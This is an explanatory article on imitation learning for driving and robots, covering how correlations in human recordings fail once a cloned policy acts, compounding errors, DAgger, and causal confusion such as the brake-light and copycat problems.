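# Whether correlations learned from human behavior still hold when an AI acts on them

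## Predicting what people do and acting in their place

Many AI systems learn to act from records of people acting. A carmaker can record what drivers saw through the windshield and when they braked, train a neural network to predict the braking from the view, and connect its output to the brakes. Researchers call this imitation learning. It is appealing because nobody has to write down the rules of driving. While a person still drives, the network only predicts. Once its output controls the brakes, it replaces the driver's decisions, and the correlations in the recordings may or may not still hold.

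Some correlations learned from human behavior still hold when an AI acts on them. For example, pressing the brake slows a car whoever presses it. Other correlations can mislead. Hard braking and crashes go together in recordings because drivers brake hard when they are in danger, and software that treated the braking as the cause of the crashes would be dangerous. Correlations can also change as people respond to the AI. Drivers choose how much of a gap to leave behind another car based on their feel for how people brake, and they may change that gap after a few weeks behind cars that brake differently. Machine learning, statistics and economics each have a literature on part of this problem, often under different names.

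A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for whatever the agent observes. Every driver has one, even if it is unwritten. Behavior cloning trains a policy by supervised learning on pairs of what a person observed and what the person then did. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trace the method to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. The expert is whoever supplies the actions to copy; it may drive badly, and it may be a program. For one test in *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) recorded a rule-based driving program and discarded the runs in which it crashed or left the road. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Covariate shift is the narrower case in which the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same.

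### Observing an action and setting it

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing a variable and setting it with an espresso machine that has a pressure gauge on its boiler. Someone who reads the gauge learns the pressure, so the probability of a given pressure y depends on the reading a, written P(y | a). Someone who breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero learns nothing about the pressure and doesn't change it. Setting a variable from outside the system in this way is called an intervention. The probability of y when an intervention sets a is written P(y | do(a)), and here it equals P(y).

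Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain intervention as an edit to a computer program. Suppose a program generates the world line by line, with each line computing one variable from its causes plus some noise. Conditioning on a value of *a* means running the program many times and keeping only the runs in which *a* took that value. Intervening means replacing the line that computes *a* with a constant and running the altered program. The later lines run as before, but the causes of *a* no longer affect it.

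The relationship between braking and crashes depends on a third variable, whether there is a hazard on the road. In an invented example, a hazard is present in 100 of 1,000 moments of driving. When there is a hazard, the chance of a crash is 10% if the car brakes hard and 50% if it doesn't brake. On a clear road, there are no crashes either way.

| | Driver brakes hard | Driver does not |
|---|---|---|
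| Hazard ahead | 90 moments, 9 crashes | 10 moments, 5 crashes |
| Road clear | 10 moments, no crashes | 890 moments, no crashes |

In these records 9% of the moments with hard braking end in a crash (9 of 100), against about 0.6% of those without (5 of 900). Now set the brake from outside. If the car braked hard at all 1,000 moments it would crash 10 times, or 1%. If it never braked it would crash 50 times, or 5%. Braking goes with a crash risk sixteen times higher and cuts the risk to a fifth. The hazard, call it u, produces the reversal, and two formulas show where it enters:

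P(y | a) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) · P(u | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) · P(u)

The two lines differ only in the last term. If we see a driver brake, a hazard is likely (90%), but if we make a car brake, the probability of a hazard stays at 10%. A confounder is a variable, such as u, that influences two others and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Hardt and Recht call the second line the adjustment formula. Anyone who has recorded u can compute it from ordinary data.

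In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) matched braking data from connected cars with public crash records in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes, even after controlling for traffic volume, road type, slope and ramps. At one California freeway merge, hard braking was about 70 times as frequent as on the state's average freeway, and a crash occurred roughly every six weeks. Arora and Li draw no conclusion about individual drivers. The correlation is useful for identifying dangerous roads, but it would be a bad guide to whether a car should brake, because drivers also brake hard to avoid crashes.

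The nearest large-scale evidence on the effect of braking itself comes from cars that brake automatically when their sensors detect an imminent collision. MITRE (2025), an American nonprofit research organization, used police records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states and reported 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars with automatic emergency braking. A later analysis, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, reported a reduction of up to 60% in rear-end crashes with injuries. Both analyses compare cars that people chose to buy, so they are not experiments either, and the systems brake only in danger. Still, they associate automatic braking with fewer crashes, which is the opposite direction from the roadside correlation.

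### The probability of a recorded history

Driving is a long run of such choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. Write s for what the recording contains at a given moment (the camera image, the car's speed), a for the action, and u for whatever the driver knew that the recording lacks, say a siren or a pedestrian's glance. The driver's policy is b(a | s, u). The world's response, P(s′ | s, a, u), is the probability of the next situation s′. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) sets the problem up from these ingredients, with a starting distribution d₀ and a response that also covers the next hidden state. The probability of a whole history under the human driver is then a product:

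P_b(history) = d₀(s₀, u₀) · ∏ₜ [ b(aₜ | sₜ, uₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, uₜ) ]

Deployment replaces one factor. The AI's policy π(a | s) takes the place of b, without access to u:

P_π(history) = d₀(s₀, u₀) · ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, uₜ) ]

Kaddour and colleagues call a replacement like this a soft intervention, meaning that the action still depends on the situation but follows a new rule. The assumption that the other factors stay the same is causal and doesn't follow from the rules of probability. The chain rule lets us split a joint probability into factors in any order, including from effects to causes. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of rain and slippery pavement. A model that puts slipperiness first and rain second can fit recorded weather as well as one that puts rain first, but it gives nonsensical predictions about what would happen if someone dried the pavement.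 We have reason to expect the other factors to stay the same when one changes only if the factors follow the direction of cause.

Dividing the second product by the first leaves something simple:

P_π(history) / P_b(history) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ, uₜ)

The starting state and the world's response cancel, so someone who knew both policies could in principle reweight the old records to estimate how the new policy would perform, without putting a car on the road. This can fail for three reasons, each corresponding to a way in which a learned relation fails. The human's probability b may be close to zero for actions the AI takes, so that the records contain almost no histories of the kind the AI will produce. b may depend on u, which nobody recorded. Or the world's response may differ between the two products, so that it does not cancel.

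### How a learned relation fails

Even if the world responds to the AI's actions just as it did to people's, the AI may reach situations where its estimates are poor. Behavior cloning minimizes the average error over the states the expert visited, but in use the errors that matter are those in the states the AI visits. If a car trained this way drifts half a meter toward the curb, it has to steer back, and careful drivers left few examples of how to do that. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, concludes that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary evidence of driving ability but not sufficient.

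Canevaro and colleagues measured how much this can lower driving scores on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. They trained the same small network in two ways. With behavior cloning, it scored 53.64. When it instead drove in simulation, experienced the consequences of its own steering, and was rewarded for staying near the human's recorded position and speed, it scored 90.38. Both methods used the human recordings as the standard, so the gap comes from how the network learned from them, though the comparison doesn't show how much of it is due to unfamiliar states alone. A separate test examined such states more directly by adding random noise to the controls, which pushed the car off its intended path. On a version of the benchmark where other cars react, their policy stayed above 82 despite the noise, while a leading imitation planner fell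 to nearly 40.

A relation can also fail because it existed only through the way the human chose. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to the very ill and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well. If the treatments work equally well, the records will nonetheless show the expensive one going with worse outcomes, and a system that chose treatments on that basis would be acting on the doctor's habits. In the notation above, the response that the records display is

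P_b(s′ | s, a) = Σ_u P(s′ | s, a, u) · P_b(u | s, a)

and its last term contains b, because the human's action carries information about u. The AI's action carries no such information, since π never looked at u. For this reason *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) insists that anyone estimating the value of a new policy must use the interventional probabilities of the next state, the ones under do(a), in place of the observed ones. The braking example shows the price. The driver there crashed 14 times in 1,000 moments. A clone blind to hazards that braked exactly as often, 10% of the time but at random, would crash 46 times.

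The false relation can also be between the expert's action and something in plain view. In an example that de Haan and colleagues made well known, a network brakes because the brake light on the dashboard is on. Canevaro and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they gave their policies information about the car's motion that any driver would want, such as its speed, acceleration and steering angle. The score of a cloned transformer (the network design behind most large language models) dropped from 61.25 to 54.76. Their small cloned network lost about one point, while the version that had practiced driving gained more than eleven. They think cloning picked up accidental correlations between the car's present motion and the expert's next move. The results fit that interpretation, but the test did not include inspecting the networks to confirm it.

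The last possibility is that the response itself changes, because it contains people. Let h stand for what the other road users do and c for the rule by which they do it. Then

P(s′ | s, a, u) = Σ_h c(h | s, a, u) · W(s′ | s, a, u, h)

where W is the part that physics settles. Other drivers who brake when the car in front brakes cause no trouble here: they respond to the action, c already covers that, and the records contain it. The trouble comes when people respond to the policy. Pedestrians who find out that a certain make of car always yields may start stepping out in front of it, and c becomes a different rule, of which the old recordings hold no example. Economists know this as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's argument about models that governments use to choose policy.

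Driving research often assumes that other road users do not react to the car. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, assumed that the car's actions do not influence its surroundings, and their policy still took first place on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard, where traffic does react. A policy can therefore do well despite this false assumption, but some policies do worse when traffic reacts. nuPlan has one test in which the other cars replay their recorded movements and another in which they follow simple rules and react. Four imitation planners that Canevaro and colleagues compared lost between 7 and 11 points when moved from the replayed traffic to the reacting traffic, and their own policy lost about 4. Replaying the human driver's recorded path, a perfect copy of the expert, scored 82.02 among reacting cars, below the trained policy's 86.51.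 The reacting drivers are programs with fixed rules, so these results show how a changed response affects a policy but not how real people would adapt.

### When nothing fails

Records of human behavior are enough to work out how an AI's policy would perform if they include everything that influenced both the human's choice and what followed, if they contain plenty of examples of every action the AI will take in every situation it will reach, and if the world responds to those actions as it did before. Under these conditions, the response observed after an action is the response the action causes. An AI that copies an expert closely enough will also do about as well as the expert did.

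The first of these conditions is stricter than it needs to be. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) notes that a hidden variable does no harm if it has no effect on the next state. A driver's taste in music may affect when he brakes, but if it affects nothing else, the records can safely omit it. If the action was chosen by a coin toss, b cannot depend on u, so the records show what an intervention would produce. A system that only forecasts what drivers will do, while they go on driving as before, can use any correlation, including the one with brake lights, because b is still in the product.

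Coverage is the easiest of the three conditions to check, because an engineer can count examples. Engineers can see how people react to the policy only after it is in use. It is harder still to check whether the recording left out something that mattered. Kaddour and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to verify from the data alone that there are no hidden confounders, no matter how many hours of driving the data contain.

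## How small copying errors build up

A cloned driving policy causes part of the covariate shift it meets on the road, and the shift can get worse with every step. If the policy steers slightly too little in a bend, the car ends up a little wide of the expert's usual line, where few recorded frames resemble the view. The network extrapolates from well-centered driving, so a second error is more likely than the first was. That error takes the car wider still, to views that are even rarer in the recordings. Errors build up this way because each one changes the policy's next input, whereas mislabeling a photograph doesn't change which photograph an image classifier gets next.

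In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained policies to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. When a policy failed to jump in time, it often got stuck against the obstacle, because no recording showed how to get over one from right beside it. More recordings of the planner did not help, because they contained more of the same well-timed jumps.

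### Two bounds on the damage

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a clone's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length. In their analysis, a task has T steps (its horizon), and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the average fraction of steps at which the clone's action differs from the expert's, in states that the expert visits. Engineers can estimate ε from held-out recordings.

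Now imagine the clone and the expert starting from the same place, with the same traffic and the same luck. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states. The chance that they first disagree at step t is therefore no higher than the clone's error rate at step t of the expert's own drives. Adding up over all T steps, the chance that they ever part is at most Tε. After that the clone might pay the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Writing J for the expected total cost, π for the clone and b for the expert, we get

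J(π) − J(b) ≤ T · Tε = T²ε

The second bound, from Ross and colleagues, uses the error rate in the states that the clone itself visits. Call it ε′. Let the clone drive the first k steps and the expert the rest, so that k = 0 is the pure expert and k = T the pure clone. Raising k by one changes a single decision, in a state that the clone reached by its own driving. If the two agree there, nothing changes. If they disagree, the wrong action costs at most some amount u, given that the expert drives from then on. Summing over the T changes gives

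J(π) − J(b) ≤ u · Tε′

The value of u depends on what we assume about recovery. If the expert could bring the car back to normal within a few steps of any mistake, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a single wrong action ruins the drive, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

Some numbers show how far apart the two cases are. Take a drive of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.0001, and suppose first that the clone never recovers from an error. It makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and that error spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum to explain the quadratic growth:

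Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≈ 48 steps

Suppose a model trained to copy human driving has a 0.0001 chance of making an error at each step of a 1,000-step drive, and cannot recover once it makes one. Only about one drive in ten contains an error, but on average about half the steps in such a drive are bad, so the expected number of bad steps per drive is about 48. If the model could correct each error at once, the expected number would be 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive raises the expected number to 187 without recovery, almost four times as many, and to 0.2 with immediate correction.

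The example uses one error rate for both cases, but ε and ε′ can be very different for the same network. A clone that errs once in 10,000 steps on recordings may err on every other step when it is halfway off the road. The second bound is useful only if training makes ε′ small, which requires finding out what the expert would do in the states the clone reaches. Nobody can collect those states in advance, because they depend on what the clone does.

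### Labeling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues solved this with a loop that they named DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the trained policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
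5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take over at random moments during step 2, so that the run does not consist mostly of states a better policy would never reach.

The proof uses results from online learning, which studies predictors that face a changing series of tests. It treats each round as a new test that depends on the previous policy, and it requires a strongly convex training loss. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the series falls short of the expert by at most uTε* plus a constant, where ε* is the error of the best single policy on the states pooled from all rounds. The guarantee is weak if mistakes are hard to recover from, which makes u large, or if no policy of the chosen kind can match the expert on the pooled states, which makes ε* large.

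The three researchers tested DAgger with a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A simple linear controller steered the kart using a shrunken image of the screen. With plain cloning, extra laps by the human didn't change the number of falls, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

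Each round took about 1,000 labels, so learning to drive perfectly on one video game track took around 15,000. The Mario experiment used 5,000 per round for 20 rounds, but the expert there was a program, so labeling needed only computing time. A person has to judge every state individually. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the task as deciding whether one agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have been. On a real road, step 2 also means letting a half-trained policy steer.

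The same problem appears in tasks that don't involve steering a vehicle. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. Accuracy was 82% when the program read each letter alone, 83.6% when it was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when it was trained with its own guesses. Training with its own guesses helped only modestly, probably because the previous guess is a small part of the input and one misread letter doesn't make the program misread the rest of the word.

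### Whether the growth is really quadratic

The T² bound describes a worst case, and researchers have long argued about how much it reveals about actual learners. Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound is tight by constructing a task in which a policy with error rate ε does that badly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning copies the expert perfectly in that task after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows how badly a policy with a given error rate can do, but not how badly a learner will do with a given set of demonstrations.

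Rajaraman and colleagues then asked the second question for small problems in which the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and time step. With S states and N demonstrations, the worst-case shortfall grows as S·T²/N. No algorithm can avoid the T² growth, even one that can query the expert as DAgger does, because the learner can only guess in a state it has never seen. But this setting doesn't assume that mistakes are recoverable, and the learner can't apply what it learns about step 10 to step 11, whereas neural networks normally use the same weights at every step.

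Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under different assumptions plain cloning escapes the square. The clone must minimize the logarithmic loss, which charges log(1/π(a | s)) for each recorded action: nothing if the policy gave that action probability 1, and more and more as the probability falls toward zero. Language models train on the same loss. The expert must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state. The set of policies that training can choose from must contain the expert's own policy, and its size must not grow with T, which in practice means sharing parameters across time steps. With M policies to choose from and n demonstrations, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

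J(π) − J(b) ≤ 8T · log(2M/δ) / n

To keep the loss below a fixed amount, one needs a number of demonstrations proportional to T instead of T².

The proof replaces the error rate per step with q, the chance that clone and expert disagree anywhere in a whole run. Their histories are identical until they first disagree, so q is the same whether the expert or the clone chooses the actions, and a bound on q in the expert's runs also holds in the clone's. The clone does as well as the expert in a run with no disagreement and worse by at most T in any other run, so on average it does worse by at most Tq. Foster and colleagues show that training with logarithmic loss keeps q to about log(M)/n, however long the runs are.

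The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together here. The error rate per step can be as high as log(M)/n only if the errors bunch together in a few runs, but the damage reaches T²ε only if they spread out, one to a run. In the worked example, if q stayed the same when the drive doubled in length, the expected number of bad steps would rise from 48 to about 97, not to 187.

Foster and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They describe a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every mistake is easy to recover from, but no algorithm beats a loss proportional to T/n. This includes algorithms that query the expert, so under these assumptions DAgger does not improve the worst case. It can still help in particular problems. In one example, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, while the second move is simple and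 can repair any first move. A learner limited to recordings has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the repair. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but they expect querying to help in practice in ways the theory doesn't yet capture.

In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the expert's reward that the clone lost hardly grew as the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences get longer. All these experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the policies available to the clone included the expert's.

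There is no guarantee that any available policy matches a human expert exactly. If even the best one differs from the expert at some fraction of the T steps, cloning that counts errors can again lose T² times that fraction. Logarithmic loss avoids this only if some available policy stays close to the expert over whole runs. People also vary their actions, and Foster and colleagues found that for such experts the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², even if the learner can query the expert. The linear result is a good reason to doubt that cloning must fail on long tasks, but it is weaker evidence about clones of human drivers.

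### When actions are continuous

The proof also depends on the clone matching the expert's action exactly. That is possible for chess moves or words. But a steering angle is a real number, and a network that predicts it to within a hundredth of a degree has still not matched it, so q is 1 and the bound gives no useful limit. How far the clone drifts from the expert then depends on whether small differences shrink or grow over time.

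Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they can grow exponentially. They give a simple example of the mechanism. Let x be the distance from the expert's path and u the correction that the policy applies, and suppose that

xₜ₊₁ = ξ · g · xₜ + uₜ

where g is greater than 1 and ξ is either +1 or −1. An expert who stays exactly on the path keeps x at zero, and at zero the two versions of the system behave identically, so the demonstrations never reveal ξ. Close to the path, any smooth policy acts roughly like u = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies the distance by g + k if ξ is +1, and by k − g if it is −1. Whatever k is, at least one of these is g or more in size. With g = 1.1, an initial error of 0.0001 grows past 1 in 97 steps.

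This example is unstable, meaning that a small push grows unless someone corrects it. The main theorem covers systems where the effect of a push dies away, both by itself and under the expert's control. It uses two systems, each with its own expert, whose demonstrations look the same. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other. A learner that copies the demonstrations still has to respond somehow in the direction they leave out, and every smooth response amplifies errors in one of the two systems. The learner's error in use then exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. For 200 steps, 1.05^T is more than 17,000.

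In a simulation of a stable system, the cloned policy's error on held-out data fell during training while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because their effects fade in a stable system, while the effects of a consistently wrong reaction accumulate.

The theorem applies to any algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone, provided that the resulting policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and has no randomness beyond noise of a fixed shape. A second theorem, for systems that may be unstable, requires none of those conditions on the policy, and the growth can reach 2^T. Both theorems assume the learner doesn't know how the system responds. Rounding the steering angle to a few hundred values would make exact matches possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues note that the rounding error can compound. They also prove that plain cloning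 avoids the exponential growth if the expert can stabilize the system and the demonstrations scatter widely enough around the expert's usual path.

### Action chunks and added noise

Robot builders found partial remedies, such as action chunking, before there was a theory of why they work. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from the current state, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy predicts again from a new state. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, showed why this can be safer than choosing a new action at every step, even though the robot doesn't respond to anything that happens in between. In a stable system, deviations shrink while the robot follows a fixed sequence. They grow only through the policy's faulty reactions to them,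 and chunking makes those reactions less frequent. If the chunks are long enough and the policy would stabilize some simulated version of the system, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability.

The tests used a simulated robot task of hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations. Executing slightly longer chunks of predicted actions sharply raised the success rate. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action brought no comparable gain, so the benefit does not come only from training the network to look ahead. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose motion is not stable on its own, chunking severely hurt performance.

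Unstable systems need different data, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations. The noise pushes the system off the expert's path, and the recordings then show how the expert returns to it. The robot executes the noisy action, but the data keep the action the expert intended. Recording the noisy action instead ruined the HalfCheetah policy at high noise levels. Some demonstrations must also stay free of noise, because otherwise the clone learns about the area around the path but too little about the path itself. If the expert's control is stable and everything involved is smooth, the clone's error in use grows at most in proportion to T.

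On HalfCheetah, adding random noise did about as well as DAgger, and it saved considerable expert time because the experimenters collected all the data at once and never had to run a half-trained policy. However, the experts were again trained networks, which might tolerate disturbances better than a human driver. Zhang and colleagues also caution that random noise may not suit robots that do delicate work with their hands, and they leave open how much repeatedly querying the expert would improve on noise alone.

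As of late 2025, some researchers credit the recent successes of robots that learn from demonstrations to three practices: action chunking, careful selection of the demonstrations, and generative models such as diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The usual argument for diffusion policies is that people do the same task in several ways, and a network that predicts the average of those ways would do none of them. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies reduced compounding error even in simulations where the expert had only one way of acting.

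In many robot arms, the learned policy sets a target position for the hand, and a fast conventional controller moves the joints to reach it. This further protects against the buildup of errors, because the controller corrects small deviations many times a second. The policy is in effect steering a stable system, the kind in which chunking works.

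## Mistaking a sign of the human's action for its cause

A cloned policy can also fail in situations that the recordings cover well, because it responds to the wrong part of what it sees. In the brake-light example, de Haan and colleagues imagine two networks that learn to brake from the same drives. The first sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well on recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first network learned to predict braking from the light, so it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

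In causal confusion, a cloned policy relies on features that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them. The sign of it is that the policy does worse at the task when it receives more information.

The causal graph behind the example is small. Let Z stand for the previous moment, including whether the driver was braking. Z influences everything the camera now shows, such as the distance to a pedestrian (X₁) and the brake light (X₂). Only the pedestrian influences the driver's next action, A:

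Z → X₁ → A

Z → X₂

The light correlates with A because both depend on Z. A driver who was braking a moment ago has turned on the light and is probably still close to the pedestrian, so the driver is likely to keep braking. Once the clone drives, its own last action replaces the driver's in Z. The light then shows only what the clone just did, though the pedestrian is still as good a reason to brake as before.

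Someone could test for an arrow from the light to the driver by switching the light on by hand. The driver would ignore it, so P(A | do(X₂)) equals P(A), even though P(A | X₂) does not. De Haan and colleagues prove that if every arrow in the graph leaves some statistical trace, a model that predicts the driver's response to every intervention of this kind must have the right arrows.

### Accurate on the records, useless in the car

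Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps. The driver brakes or accelerates at each step and switches between the two 50 times. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 950 steps right, or 95%. A policy that watches the road and gets 90% of the steps right, including 45 of the 50 switches, makes 100 mistakes, twice as many as the first policy. An engineer who chose between them by accuracy on recordings would pick the one that repeats the previous action.

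The copier repeats the last action, so if the car is waiting at a red light, it keeps braking after the light turns green, and if the car is already moving, it never stops. This failure is hard to see in the recordings because the driver supplies the "last action" at every step. Each time the copier misses a switch, the driver's own choice corrects it one step later, but nobody corrects it when the copier drives. Measuring accuracy on the 50 switches alone would reveal the problem, since the copier gets none of them right.

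de Haan and colleagues created this situation on purpose in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One set of clones received the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number drawn on the screen. The other set had random noise in that place, or the plain game image. The networks and demonstrations were the same, and all the clones had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the others and played worse.

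The experts in those tests were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) found the same effect using 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. Drawing the previous action on the screen lowered the clone's average score in every game. The score fell from 8,646 to 3,597 in Q*bert but hardly changed in Freeway.

In more realistic driving, a policy's input can contain information about the past even if no one deliberately adds it. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who compared two policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one that received the car's recent positions and one that did not. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better.

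| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history drove worse, even though the training data included deliberate disturbances, which should help a clone recover from its errors. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because the policy predicted held-out recordings better. However, the collision counts varied widely, and the table doesn't show which part of the history caused the worse driving.

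### Searching for the real causes

A statistical test on the recordings can fail to pick out the true causes of an action. A common test checks whether a feature still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, where two of the three inputs are real causes of the expert's action and the third, the previous action, is not. Taken alone, the real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, so the test would rule out all three as causes. This happens because the simulator computes the car's present state exactly from the previous state and action, so the present state adds no information. Much of what a real camera records is predictable in the same way.

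Their remedy is therefore to experiment. With n features, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Write a set as a list G of n ones and zeros. A single network learns all the corresponding policies together, because each training example comes with a random G that blanks out the features marked zero:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. After training, the network can act on any chosen set of features, and the remaining task is to find the best set.

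One way to find the right set of features is to pick a set, run its policy for an episode and record the total reward. Thirty features would give about a billion sets, too many to try, so the search uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward and tries promising sets next. The final policy uses the features with positive weights. The other way is to collect the states where the policies for different sets disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favor the sets whose policies match the expert's answers.

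On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs recovered nearly all the performance lost to the extra input, and the search selected the true causes. Expert queries recovered part of that performance. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to do comparably well. On the Atari games, only the trial runs helped. But someone has to be able to score trial runs, and they put policies that ignore the pedestrian in control of the car.

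The search also needs disentangled features, meaning that each number describes one thing. A single pixel doesn't do this, so for the Atari games a second network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. To test how much this matters, the experimenters mixed the three MountainCar inputs by a fixed rotation, so that every number combined causes with nuisance variables. This lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the search used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries.

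In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a method that needs neither rewards nor expert queries. Whoever collects the demonstrations can usually choose how each one starts, so the method sets the starting state at random. It then masks every feature that doesn't depend on some part of that state that also affects what the expert does soon afterward. They prove that the method never masks a true cause if the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a known number of steps and isn't itself misled by irrelevant features, though it may keep some false causes. They illustrate it on two simple control tasks, and it too requires disentangled features.

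### Copycats and cars that stay stopped

Engineers often have good reason to give a policy recent observations as well as the current one. For example, two camera frames show how fast other cars are moving, which a single frame can't. But two frames also reveal what the driver just did, and the policy can learn to repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem and expect it wherever the expert's successive actions are similar and the policy can work out the last one from its inputs.

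They looked for it in six simulated robots whose inputs gave the positions of the joints but not their speeds, so a policy needed at least two frames to infer speed. For each robot, they trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in all six cases. On Hopper, the average squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. A two-legged walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and some clones for the running robot HalfCheetah never started to move. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned.

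The fix trains two networks against each other. An encoder turns the recent frames into a short list of features, from which the policy chooses its action. An adversary is trained to recover the previous action from those features, and the encoder is trained to prevent it. The adversary also receives the correct next action, because the previous action usually equals the next one, and hiding both would ruin the policy. Given the next action, the adversary can gain only from information about the past that the next action doesn't already contain, and the encoder can remove that information without losing anything the policy needs. A further penalty discourages the encoder from passing on more information than necessary.

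With this change, the reward on Hopper rose from 293 to 1,086, against 1,780 for the expert. HalfCheetah rose from 820 to 1,250, close to its expert's 1,336, but a simulated humanoid improved only from 565 to 671, while its expert earned 4,963. On Hopper, the usual measure, error in predicting held-out actions, was a poor guide to reward. A version with the adversary but without the extra penalty had ten times the error of the plain clone, yet earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues found little improvement when the policy worked from images, which is the case that matters most for driving.

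The inertia problem, which Codevilla and colleagues described in 2019, can arise even in a clone that receives no history, as long as it knows the car's current speed. In recorded driving, a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later, so the clone can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. The same mechanism may explain why Canevaro and colleagues' cloned transformer drove worse once it received the car's speed and acceleration.

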